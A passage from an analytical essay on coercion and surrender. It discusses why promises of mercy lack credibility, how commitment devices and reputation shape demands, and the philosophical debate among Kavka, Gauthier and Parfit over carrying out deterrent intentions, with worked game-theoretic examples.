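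Schelling also explains why assurances are harder to give when the threat is *compellent*, meaning that it is intended to make the target change something. A deterrent threat is intended to stop the target from acting, and its assurance becomes more credible with each day that the target stays back and nobody shoots. A compellent threat has no such record. Someone who orders an opponent to retreat a mile has to persuade him that no demand for a second mile will follow, which is hard to show beforehand without a long history of keeping such promises. The demand is also less clear, because "stop" has an obvious meaning but "go back" doesn't specify how far. A demand for surrender is compellent, so it has both problems.

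Friendly words aren't enough to make a promise of mercy believable. As the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025) explains, a party making a threat can't sensibly tell its target that it means no harm. It has to convince the target that it would do harm and that the harm depends on what the target does.

Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the accompanying assurance less believable, a problem that *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) calls the assurance dilemma. In the running example, suppose the stronger party hardens its threat, so that a fight would leave the weaker party with −40 instead of −20. If nothing else changes, the weaker party will now resist only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is above 45 percent, rather than 25 percent. But if the display of ruthlessness also raises its estimate of that chance from 20 to 50 percent, it will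 resist the harsher threat, even though it would have surrendered to the milder one.

Pauly thinks governments neglect assurances. He counted the threats and assurances in US national security strategies published since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. He also cites three estimates of how often American threats have succeeded, which range from 18 to 31 percent. Weak assurances may partly explain why so many of these threats failed, but the success rates alone can't establish that. The political scientist Phil Haun argues instead that the demands often put the target's survival at risk even if the stronger party keeps its word.

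### Does power make promises less believable?

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that strength makes a party's threats more believable but its assurances less so. A stronger party is more likely to win a fight, which also makes it easier to come back with another demand after the first one succeeds. More power therefore gives the target more reason both to surrender and to resist, and theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

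This differs from the problem of shifting power because the assurance may be weak even if surrender hardly changes the balance between the two sides. The stronger party was already strong enough to return. Cebul and colleagues also distinguish their explanation from one in which the target fights to look tough and discourage later demands. In theirs, the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it would gain nothing by conceding and holds on to what it has for as long as it can.

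Iraq is their clearest example. In the years after the first Gulf War, its foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that his country had no guarantee against another attack whether it complied or not. In 2002 and 2003 the American government demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but wouldn't promise that he could stay in power if he did. A ruler who expects an invasion either way has little reason to cooperate.

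To test the theory, Cebul and colleagues ran a survey experiment in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader promised peaceful relations afterwards and threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. American experts in the story took this threat to mean provocations against US forces in the region.

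The researchers randomly varied two details. The first was whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region. The second was whether China had respected a deal it made with Vietnam five years earlier to divide another group of islands, or had tried to reopen the deal with demands for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States accepted. The first answer measures the credibility of the threat, and the second measures the credibility of the assurance. Finally, respondents chose a response on a four-point scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

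| Outcome | Effect of Chinese military superiority | Effect of China having kept the earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | About 0 |
| Credibility of the assurance (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

The results supported both parts of the theory. Greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less believable, while a record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat. In a simulation that held other characteristics at their averages, the record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

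But greater power made respondents less willing to resist overall, as a defender of surrender would predict. The researchers estimated that the loss of trust did increase resistance, but that the greater fear of the threat outweighed it. This estimate could be wrong if an unmeasured factor influenced both respondents' beliefs and their willingness to resist, which the researchers can't rule out. They suggest that greater power could increase resistance when a threat is already highly believable, since it would then add little fear and still reduce trust. The experiment didn't test this, because the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat.

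The effects are also modest, at a fraction of a point on each scale. The respondents were advising a superpower about islands that another country administers, not deciding whether to disarm or put their own lives in a stronger party's hands. The experiment is good evidence that people consider whether a promise will hold when they decide how to answer a threat. It is much weaker evidence of how a nearly helpless party would weigh the same doubt, because that party's fear of being wrong would be far greater.

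### Making the promise believable

If distrust is the obstacle, the stronger party has a reason to reduce it, since a fight would lower its own payoff too. Pauly describes every concession as partly a bet that punishment won't follow, so some doubt can remain. In the running example, the stronger party only needs to bring the chance of betrayal below a quarter.

A weaker party that doubts a promise of mercy can surrender in stages. It gives up a little, sees whether the stronger party keeps its promise, and then gives up a little more. As long as it still has some means of fighting, it can stop if the stronger party cheats. A later model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, offers some support for this approach. In the model, two states bargain over territory, and each piece that one gains makes it more likely to win a war. If power shifts smoothly as territory changes hands, no war occurs.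 War becomes possible when a single concession causes a jump in power, for instance because it includes a mountain pass or a river crossing. Powell estimates that the jump must be fairly large. If fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, the gaining side's chance of winning would have to rise by about 11 percentage points at once.

But the peace in this model is a poor one for the losing side. In each round its opponent demands just enough to leave it indifferent between fighting and giving in, so it never fights and can go on losing ground. Conceding in stages may therefore prevent a war without protecting the terms. Schelling describes the same process when a stronger party breaks an agreement in small steps, which he calls salami tactics. A child who has been told not to go into the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight,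 because no single step seems worth a fight. Some surrenders also can't be spread out. Handing over the one fortress that protects a city shifts power suddenly, even if the garrison leaves gradually.

The stronger party could instead give up some of its own advantage. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain too, so the rivals had less reason to attack. This can work when the sides are fairly close in strength. A vastly stronger party would have to give up a great deal before a disarmed opponent could resist it again.

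A third party could also guarantee the terms, as a sheriff could have done for the gunslingers. The guarantor must be willing to act and able to make the stronger party lose more from betrayal than it would gain, even if it couldn't defeat that party. Such a guarantor may be hard to find, because one with the strength and will to enforce the terms might have prevented the original demand. Its promise also has to be believable. Schelling recalls that Rome once declined to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum, which Hannibal then destroyed. When Roman envoys later asked the Volciani, another Spanish people, to join them against Carthage, an elder told them to look for allies where nobody had heard of Saguntum.

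Pauly's remedies address more ordinary reasons why punishment may follow compliance. A target often faces several demands at once, so giving way on one leaves it under threat over the others. It may face several opponents, only one of whom has promised to stop. Or its concession may reveal something, such as a secret weapons programme, that invites new threats. A threatening party can reduce these worries by tying each punishment to a single demand, showing that it controls its allies and its own hardliners, and telling the target what the threatening party already knows. Pauly developed these ideas from negotiations over the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The remedies deal with confusion about whether compliance will end the punishment, but would do little to restrain a stronger party that intends to cheat.

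The wish to protect a reputation for restraint can keep such a party from cheating. In the running example, taking back the 5 after the weaker party disarms increases the stronger party's payoff from 95 to 100. But if another target hears of it and fights instead of settling on the same terms, the stronger party gets 90 from that encounter rather than 95, which cancels the gain. A second lost settlement would leave it worse off than if it had kept its promise. Cebul and colleagues add that past restraint is evidence about what the stronger party wants. They cite Bismarck, the German chancellor, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then spent years building treaties to persuade Germany's neighbours that it wanted nothing more.

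Bismarck's successors undid much of that work. Reputations fade, and they may belong to a leader more than to a state. Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, he repeatedly sought and obtained assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011, under a different president, the United States joined a military intervention against his regime. Cebul and colleagues say the United States arguably broke its word, though the attack came eight years after the promise and followed an uprising.

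A stronger party's reputation for keeping promises protects those who surrender only while that party expects to need the reputation. A party so powerful that it will never have to bargain again loses nothing by betraying the last one to surrender. Its past restraint might still show that it is decent, but only if it kept its promises when it could have profited by breaking them. If it behaved well merely because it needed the next target's trust, its record gives the last target little reason to trust it.

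## Resisting in order to change what is demanded

Distrust can lead a weaker party to refuse terms it would accept from someone more reliable, but it may have a reason to refuse even when it trusts the stronger party completely. A stronger party that wants to avoid a fight bases its demand on how it expects the weaker party to respond, so a weaker party known to be ready to resist may face a smaller demand, or none.

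In the running example, a fight gives the stronger party 90 and the weaker party −20. A weaker party known always to surrender can lose the whole prize and other things worth up to 20, while one known to refuse anything below 10 can keep about 10. Its reputation can therefore change its payoff by up to 30, although a fight would give it −20 in both cases.

To change the demand, the weaker party has to change its situation so that it really would refuse, because the stronger party can recognise an empty threat.

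### Binding oneself

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its own freedom, because an opponent who sees that the bargainer can't back down has to do so himself. He imagines a man who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him and won't believe him if he just says he will go no higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller could still find the third person and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet, though bets with many people would be harder to cancel.

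A weaker party facing an army can't usually place a bet, but other devices work the same way. The best known is burning one's bridges. Troops who have destroyed their only way out can't retreat, so an attacker can't frighten them into leaving. Schelling thinks even a token force with no escape makes full resistance more likely. But the troops can still surrender where they stand. To bind itself against surrender, the weaker party needs something that prevents or penalizes it.

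A ruler can do this by delegating the decision to an agent with fixed orders and no means of getting new ones, or to someone who gains by carrying out the threat and doesn't bear the losses. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Some trucks carry signs telling robbers that the driver can't control the alarm and lock. The magistrates of Melos kept the Athenian envoys away from an assembly more willing to yield. This could have served the same purpose, but nothing in Thucydides suggests that they used it to get better terms.

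A third device is to cut communications, since a threat can't influence a target who never receives it. A kidnapper gets no ransom if he can't contact the victim's family, and Schelling makes the perhaps impractical suggestion that the law could confine the family as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Being out of reach helps only before the stronger party has committed itself to act, because after that the target's silence just brings on the punishment.

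Governments more often stake their standing at home or abroad. They stir up public opinion until a concession would ruin them, or they tie their position to a principle. Schelling observes that nobody could believe a union was firmly committed to a wage of exactly $2.0714, because $2.0244 would do nearly as well, but people could believe it was committed to a rule that produces $2.0714. Similarly, a small state can hold more firmly to "no foreign troops" than to a maximum number of them. These devices are all less reliable than the bet on the house. Schelling says that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and that both sides are often unsure how strong a commitment is.

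### How likely must the stronger party be to notice?

A commitment changes the demand only if the stronger party learns of it and believes it in time. Suppose the weaker party has bound itself to refuse anything below 10, and let d be the probability that the stronger party knows this when it makes its demand. If it knows, the weaker party gets about 10. If it doesn't, it demands everything, the weaker party refuses, and the fight leaves the weaker party with −20. On average the commitment is worth

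10d − 20(1 − d) = 30d − 20

Surrendering the whole prize is worth 0, so the commitment is better only if d is more than 2/3. A secret commitment is simply a way to lose 20. (Whether the weaker party should carry out its refusal after the commitment has failed is a separate problem.)

The threshold is lower if a party that always surrenders would lose more than the prize. If the stronger party would also take things worth y, surrender is worth −y, and the commitment is better when d is more than (20 − y)/30.

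| What surrender would cost beyond the prize | Commit if the chance of being noticed exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67 percent |
| 5 | 50 percent |
| 10 | 33 percent |
| 15 | 17 percent |

Insisting on less doesn't reduce the weaker party's risk if its main worry is that the stronger party won't notice the commitment. A commitment to refuse anything below 5 gains only half as much when it works and loses just as much when it fails, so d would have to be above 80 percent.

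Asking for less does help when the weaker party may misjudge how much the stronger party dislikes fighting. The weaker party can insist on 10 only because a fight would reduce the stronger party's payoff by 10. Suppose it knows only that this loss is between 5 and 15, with every value equally likely, and that the stronger party is certain to notice the commitment. If the weaker party insists on 10, the stronger party will give way half the time and fight half the time, and the weaker party's average payoff will be −5. If it insists on 5, the stronger party will always give way, and the weaker party will get 5. A party that can't measure its opponent's losses from fighting should therefore ask for less than it could probably get.

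### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

A weaker party without a binding device may still have a record of refusing. If it refuses one demand and suffers for it, later demanders may expect it to refuse them too. In the running example, a refusal leaves it 20 worse off than surrender would have. If each later demand would take 10 from it, the refusal has to deter more than two of them to be worthwhile. If there is only an even chance that later demanders will come to expect refusal, there must be more than four later demands to deter.

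Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* traces the formal debate about this reasoning to a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has a monopoly in several towns, and in each town a rival is thinking of opening a shop. The chain threatens every rival with a price war, although this would hurt the chain more than sharing the market. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it will share. The last rival knows this and enters whatever happened earlier. A price war in the second-last town would therefore deter nobody, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every rival enters and the chain never fights.

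The result is called the chain-store paradox because threatening the first few rivals seems sensible. It also applies to a weaker party that faces a known number of demands. If everyone is sure that the party prefers surrender to fighting, it can't build a reputation for fighting.

In 1982, two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, solved this problem by dropping the assumption that the rivals know the chain's payoffs. If there is even a small chance that the chain is "tough", meaning that it likes price wars, an ordinary chain can pass for a tough one by fighting early. Sharing the first market would reveal that it is ordinary. Rivals who expect the chain to fight for this reason stay out until late in the series, so it rarely has to.

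Treisman has a simpler version with two challengers. A state defends something worth 15 against each of them in turn, and each side loses 10 in a fight. Only a strong state would win the 15 by fighting. The second challenger loses 15 if it holds back. If it challenges, it loses nothing when the state is weak, because a weak state won't fight when there are no later challengers to deter. But it loses 25 when the state is strong, 15 from the defeat and 10 from the fighting. So it holds back if it thinks the chance that the state is strong is at least 15/25, or 60 percent.

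If the second challenger thinks so, even a weak state gains by fighting the first challenger. It loses 10 in that fight but keeps the 15 that the second challenger would otherwise have taken. The first challenger can foresee the fight, so it holds back too.

The bluff works only if the state might really be strong. If nobody ever chose to fight for its own sake, there would be no tough party to imitate. People who resist out of pride or principle may therefore protect others who would privately rather give in.

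### When the resister doesn't survive

A party can benefit from a reputation for resisting only if it survives. If fighting would destroy it, later demanders would have nothing to take, so deterring them would do it no good.

A refusal that ruins a city may still benefit its neighbours, allies or descendants, because a conqueror who suffers heavy enough losses there may demand less of the next city. The merchant crews' surrenders had the reverse effect, saving each crew but harming later ones. Each weaker party would prefer that someone else resist. Suppose a city loses 100 if it is destroyed, and each demand that its resistance deters would have taken 10 from another city. Its resistance must then deter more than ten demands before the cities as a group gain, and the city itself receives none of the benefit. It may still resist if it cares enough about the others, but then their welfare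 belongs among its payoffs from the start.

It is also unclear whether others will learn the lesson the resisters intended. A city's destruction shows that its people were stubborn, but also that the conqueror is willing to destroy cities. The pirates Edward Low and Bartholomew Roberts relied on this second lesson when they mistreated crews that held out. The Melians could have learned from Scione that Athens was willing to destroy cities, but they still refused to surrender.

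### Conceding to save strength

Treisman argues that the usual case for resisting ignores the resources that fighting uses up. He says a fight may improve a state's reputation and still leave it too exhausted to deter the next challenger. He defends appeasement, by which he means making concessions without getting any in return, in the hope of avoiding a conflict.

Take the same two challengers as before, but suppose that one fight halves what a strong state can win back in the next. If the state fights the first challenger, it gains 5 (the 15 it wins back minus the 10 it loses by fighting). Fighting the second would then win back only 7.5 and again lose 10, so the state would give way, and the second challenger would know this. If the state instead gives way to the first challenger, it is still at full strength and can believably threaten to fight the second. The second challenger then holds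 back, and the state keeps 15.

A weak state can do the same. The second challenger learns nothing from its concession, because a strong state would have conceded too. As in the earlier version, the strategy works only if the second challenger thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the state is strong, so it can't help a state that everyone already believes is weak.

Treisman finds both lines of thought in Machiavelli, who warned that a ruler who yields to a threat invites further demands, but also advised a ruler with several enemies to hand some possessions to one of them. He thinks the British Empire slowed its decline by conceding selectively, while Spain under Philip IV hastened its own by fighting to protect its reputation. These cases illustrate his theory, but because he chose them, they don't test it. He also accepts that yielding is never rational when the challenger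 intends to destroy its target all at once.

His strong states can win their fights, unlike a party that is certain to lose. But such a party also has something to save. In the running example, it is the ability to inflict a loss of 10 on the stronger party. If the first fight uses up half of that ability, the next demander will concede at most 5, however stubborn the weaker party now looks. This is a serious objection to resisting for the sake of reputation, because the fight that proves a weaker party's determination can also destroy its ability to inflict losses.

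### Why strong challengers ask too much

If a stronger party knew the most its opponent would accept, it would demand exactly that and there would be no fight. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser examines what happens when the stronger party has to guess. He starts from Fearon's model and adds two kinds of target, a weak one and a tough one that minds the costs of war less.

Suppose the prize is 100 and the challenger has a 60 percent chance of winning it in a war. War costs the challenger 10, a tough target 10 and a weak target 20. A tough target expects 30 from war (40 less 10), so it will accept a demand of up to 70. A weak target expects 20 and will accept up to 80. If the challenger asks for 70, it is sure to get it. If it asks for 80, it gets 80 from a weak target but has to fight a tough one, and it expects only 50 from war. Asking for 80 is better on average if the chance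 of meeting a tough target is below one in three.

Now suppose that a second dispute may follow, and that both sides give it half the weight of the first. A target that accepted 80 would reveal that it was weak and face a demand for 80 again. If it refused, the challenger would think it was tough and ask for only 70 next time. That difference of 10 in the second dispute is worth 5 now, so a weak target will no longer accept more than 75 in the first. A challenger willing to gamble foresees this and asks for 75, which a weak target accepts and only a tough target refuses. The weak target gets better terms without fighting because it would have refused 80.

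Sechser concludes from this that a target that already seems tough will often give in, because the challenger deliberately asks for only 70. Giving in then doesn't harm the target's reputation, since tough and weak targets would both have accepted. So an observer can't tell which states are irresolute just by counting how often they yield to threats.

The model also implies that stronger challengers fail more often. Suppose the challenger grows stronger, so that it would lose only 5 from a war, while a tough target would lose 12 and a weak one 24. It will now gamble whenever the chance of a tough target is below about 41 percent, up from 33 percent. If every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand, the risk that its first demand will fail rises from about 6 percent to about 9. Taking this greater risk is rational, because the challenger has less to lose from a war and more to gain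 from finding out which kind of target it faces.

Sechser's earlier article *Goliath's Curse* (2010) attributes failed threats to a real misjudgement by the challenger. Giving in can damage a target's reputation and expose it to more demands. A challenger that understood this could compensate the target by asking for less or offering something in return, and even a target that cared about its reputation would accept. But Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the damage and compensate the target too little.

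In the running example, suppose that the weaker party would lose 25 to later demands if it surrendered, but would not face those demands if it fought and lost. Giving up the whole prize is then worth −25 to it, and fighting is worth −20, so it refuses. It would accept terms that left it 6, and the stronger party would get 94 from them, which is better than the 90 it gets from fighting. But if the stronger party thinks its opponent would lose only 15 to later demands, it demands everything, the weaker party refuses, and they fight.

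The stronger party can't correct this error just by asking, because a weaker party has reason to exaggerate how much surrender would hurt it. Sechser describes Soviet negotiators in 1939 pointing at a map and repeatedly asking the Finns whether they might give up particular islands. The Finns saw what the questions were for and refused to cooperate.

### Refusing some of the time

A weaker party that meets the same opponent repeatedly can teach it by experience to demand less, without refusing every harsh demand. Suppose the weaker party always accepts terms that leave it 5, and refuses a demand for everything with probability r. The stronger party gets 95 from the milder terms. If it demands everything, it gets 100 when the weaker party accepts and 90 when the weaker party refuses, for an average of 100 − 10r. This is less than 95 if r is more than one half. The weaker party can deter a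 less extreme demand by refusing it less often. For example, a demand that leaves the weaker party 4 yields less than the milder terms if the weaker party refuses it more than one time in six.

The mathematicians Xingru Chen and Feng Fu call strategies of this general kind "unbending". They study them in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. An extortioner can tie its cooperation to its opponent's so that it gets the larger share of any gains. Against an unbending opponent, the extortioner loses more the more unequal it tries to make the shares, so if it cares about its own payoff, it ends up offering a fair split.

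The advantage of such a strategy is that the stronger party doesn't have to believe any announcement, only notice which demands benefit it. The weaker party still loses slightly more than 10 on average each time its opponent tries the full demand. It recovers that loss after about two rounds on the milder terms if the stronger party learns and there are more rounds to come. If it faces a single demand backed by overwhelming force, it has no later rounds in which to recover the loss.

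### When both sides commit

A stronger party can bind itself in all the ways a weaker party can. If the stronger party has already bound itself to take everything or fight, the weaker party must choose between 0 and −20, and its own commitment can only hurt it. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. The advantage there goes to whoever speaks first. But if the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no deal.

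A weaker party that has bound itself to refuse anything below 10 gets −20 if the stronger party didn't notice the commitment or had bound itself first. The commitment is therefore worthwhile only if the combined chance of these failures is below one in three. Suppose the stronger party is 80 percent likely to notice and, independently, 80 percent likely to still be free to change its demand. Each risk alone would be acceptable, but together they leave a 64 percent chance of success, slightly below the two-thirds needed.

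The stronger party can also benefit from a reputation, and the running example favours it in this respect. If the weaker party holds out for the full 10, the stronger party gets about 90 whether it concedes or fights, so even a slight wish to discourage later refusals will make it prefer to fight. If the weaker party holds out for only 5, fighting leaves the stronger party 5 worse off than conceding would. It recovers this loss once the fight persuades one later opponent not to hold out for 5, and it gains from each further opponent it deters. The weaker party had to deter more than two later demands to recover its loss of 20, and it might not be there to benefit. A stronger party that meets many weaker ones is therefore often better placed to build a reputation for never backing down.

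The advantage of moving first creates a further danger, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls a commitment race. Each side wants to bind itself before the other does, so each has a reason to commit before it has learned much about its opponent. Hasty commitments are more likely to collide and to be badly chosen. For example, a party in a hurry may hold out for 10 against an opponent who would rather fight than concede more than 6. Schelling notes, however, that the fear of a collision discourages people from committing.

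When two commitments collide, both sides want a way out, but they disagree about who should retreat, because the settlement depends on which side does. Schelling suggests giving the opponent an excuse by finding a reading of his pledge that lets him concede without seeming to break it. This works better when the pledge is vague, though a vague pledge is also less threatening.

The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied a more systematic remedy. Two sides that bargain through representatives can agree beforehand that if the result is a fight, a less destructive contest with the same winner will replace it. The representatives are otherwise left to bargain as they would have anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an arrangement a *safe Pareto improvement* if it is certain to leave neither side worse off than the original game would have, however the representatives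 would have played it. But less destructive fights may encourage both sides to risk more of them, so the representatives have to behave as if they still faced the original fight. Between enemies, the loser of the milder contest may also start the real fight after all, which is the problem Powell found with drawing lots.

### Fighting when nothing is hidden

The fights described so far come from ignorance, such as an unnoticed commitment or a misjudged cost. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) shows that two states may fight even if each knows everything about the other. In his model, the states divide a benefit that arrives every period. They take turns making offers, and after each refusal they can attack or remain at peace until the next offer. He deliberately makes war unattractive, in that fighting brings neither side any direct gain, both prefer peace, and lasting peace is one possible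 equilibrium.

Suppose each state now gets 50 per period. By fighting, the stronger state can reduce the weaker one to 10, while the weaker state can reduce the stronger one only to 40. If both are equally and extremely patient, Slantchev's formulas imply that equilibrium settlements can give the weaker state between about 30 and 55. The lower limit is halfway between the 50 it has and the 10 it could be reduced to. The upper limit is 50 plus half of the 10 it can take from its opponent.

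This range makes war possible. Suppose both states expect to fight for a while and then settle with 45 for the weaker state and 55 for the stronger. They also expect that whichever tries to stop early will get its worst settlement in the range, which is 30 for the weaker state and 45 for the stronger. If they are patient enough, both prefer to keep fighting until the expected settlement, although both would gain by agreeing to the same split at once. The weaker state refuses early terms because showing eagerness for peace would get it worse ones.

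So refusal can be rational even when none of Fearon's explanations applies. But the model also has equilibria in which the states settle immediately, and it doesn't explain why they would expect war rather than peace. It shows that such a war is possible, but not that it is likely. Neither side can win decisively in the model, so it fits a weaker party that can keep fighting for a long time better than one about to lose everything.

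In the example, the weaker state's best possible settlement depends on how much harm it can do. If it could reduce the stronger state's payoff by only 2 instead of 10, that settlement would fall from 55 to 51, even though its ability to endure punishment hadn't changed. Slantchev concludes that states often stop fighting because they can no longer hurt the enemy enough, and that this can happen well before either side has won.

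## Whether it is rational to carry out a commitment to resist

Suppose the weaker party has resolved to refuse any terms that leave it less than 5. The policy was worth having, because a stronger party that knew of it would have settled for 95. But this stronger party didn't notice the policy and has demanded everything. The weaker party hasn't bound itself by placing a bet or destroying its means of retreat, so it can still change its mind. Surrender is worth 0 to it and resistance −20. Philosophers have argued for nearly fifty years about whether a rational agent would carry out its resolution in this situation.

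### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nuclear-armed country that can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate, since spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end the human race. So it seems right for the country to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out.

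People usually judge an intention by the act it aims at, but Kavka argues that a deterrent intention also has effects of its own. It changes what the opponent does, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens. His paradoxes are mainly about morality, but he thinks self-interest can produce the same conflict. For example, a small country may deter a larger one by being disposed to resist any invasion, even if resisting would be suicidal.

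Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention to retaliate. To intend something rationally, an agent must be moved by reasons for doing it, and here he has reasons only for *having the intention*. He can pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counts that only as trying to form the intention. To succeed, he would have to become someone who wants to retaliate, perhaps through re-education that corrupts his values. Kavka compares this to handing control of the weapons to a vengeful officer or an automatic machine, except that the agent hands control to his own future self.

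Such cases may be rare, because bluffing is usually more promising. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis also warns against finding a paradox in every case of deterrence, since an intention may be too risky or too unlikely to work. The puzzle arises for the weaker party only if its policy was worth having.

Kavka later posed the problem without war or morality. In his toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine detects whether he has the intention, and if he has it, the money reaches his account in the morning, whether or not he goes on to drink. By the afternoon he will have no reason to drink, and since he knows that tonight, it is hard to see how he could sincerely intend to.

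Unlike the man in the toxin puzzle, who would drink after his intention to do so had earned him a million dollars, the weaker party would fight after its intention to fight had brought it no benefit.

### Gauthier on seeing a plan through

The philosopher David Gauthier thought this reasoning rests on a misunderstanding of what reasons are for. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once she has helped him, helping her in return would only make him worse off.

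Suppose that receiving help is worth 10 to him and returning it costs him 4. If they help each other he gets 6, and if he harvests alone he gets 0. He would get 10 by taking her help and giving none, but she is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar. If at each moment he does whatever is best for him from then on, she will foresee that he won't return her help and will refuse to give it, so he will get 0.

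Gauthier concludes that such a farmer is mistaken about his reasons. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, and the best course he can choose *as a whole* is to promise help sincerely and then give it. He can't choose to promise sincerely and then break the promise, because a sincere promise includes the intention to keep it. His reason to help, that helping is part of the best course, must therefore outweigh his reason not to, that he would be better off not helping once her crops ripen.

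Gauthier argues that the farmer's promise would still be insincere if he gave the plan more weight now and his own advantage more weight later, because he would know this about himself. Gauthier also rejects the idea that 0 is the best a rational person can get. He argues that being rational means choosing among the acts open to you, so it shouldn't be treated as a limit on what you can do, like a lack of strength.

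In a 1984 article, Gauthier applied the same reasoning to threats, arguing that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it was rational to retaliate. Dworkin explains in *Nuclear Intentions* that, on this view, a rational threat needs no further justification when the time comes to carry it out, whereas Kavka judges the threat and the act separately. On Gauthier's 1984 theory, it would therefore be rational for the weaker party to fight.

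He is best known for arguing that rational agents follow through on their intentions, but his 1994 theory makes an exception for roughly the weaker party's case. It treats only assurances in this way, and no longer threats, according to the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh. The difference in payoffs may explain the change. A farmer who returns his neighbour's help ends with 6, which is still better than if he had never promised, but a weaker party that carries out its failed refusal ends with −20, which is worse than the 0 it would have had with no policy.

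### Parfit's coconut and his robber

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the exception didn't go far enough. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The victim's only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier had once held that it is rational to act on any disposition one had good reason to acquire, and he accepted that this meant the victim should keep the coconut and die.

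He later held that an agent needn't stick to a disposition that he knows has failed to make his life go better. Parfit replies with a case in which the victim's disposition to ignore threats has already saved his life once. Because it has done him more good than harm, even the revised view implies that the victim should keep the coconut. In the running example, a weaker party whose policy had earned it five earlier settlements of 5 would have gained 25. It would lose 20 by fighting now, leaving a net gain of 5, so on the revised view it should fight. Parfit asks why anyone should accept death merely because a disposition once saved his life. He thinks the idea of being true to a commitment has some appeal for promises but makes little sense for threats.

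Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still an advantage. This resolves the coconut case, but it undermines his case for keeping promises. Someone who can break a promise quickly and secretly would do better to lose his trustworthiness just long enough to do so.

In Parfit's other example, Schelling's Case, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Giving in may not save them, because the robber might kill the whole family to avoid being caught. Parfit thinks it would be rational for the man to take a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless, and prepares to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. These acts do no good, since the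 robber already knows about the drug. On Gauthier's view they are rational because they come from an advantageous disposition, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

The robbery is a good objection to the claim that *every* act produced by a useful disposition is rational. But burning the manuscripts does nothing to make the man safer, so a defender of Gauthier could limit the claim to acts that the disposition needs in order to work. Keeping the coconut is such an act, since someone who gives in to threats is not a threat-ignorer. The coconut is therefore the harder case for Gauthier, and it is also much closer to the weaker party's situation.

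### The premise that divides them

The argument for fighting can be set out like this:

1. It was best for the weaker party to be disposed to refuse.
2. If it is best to have a disposition, it is rational to acquire it.
3. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
4. Therefore it is rational for the weaker party to refuse.

Parfit accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. He stresses that even by the standard of ordinary self-interest, people should acquire useful dispositions if they can. The dispute is only about whether it is rational to act on such a disposition when the agent knows the act will be worse for him.

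Kavka also rejects the third premise, but he agrees with Gauthier that a rational agent can't simply decide to do something he thinks he will have conclusive reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that the act must be rational, since otherwise rational agents would lose the benefit of intending it. Kavka concludes that they do lose this benefit, unless they can change themselves. Parfit thinks they may be able to get it by other means, such as drugs or hypnosis.

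| | Rational to acquire the resolve? | Can a rational agent acquire it just by deciding? | Rational to carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavka | Yes | No | No |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parfit | Yes | Perhaps not, but there are other ways | No |

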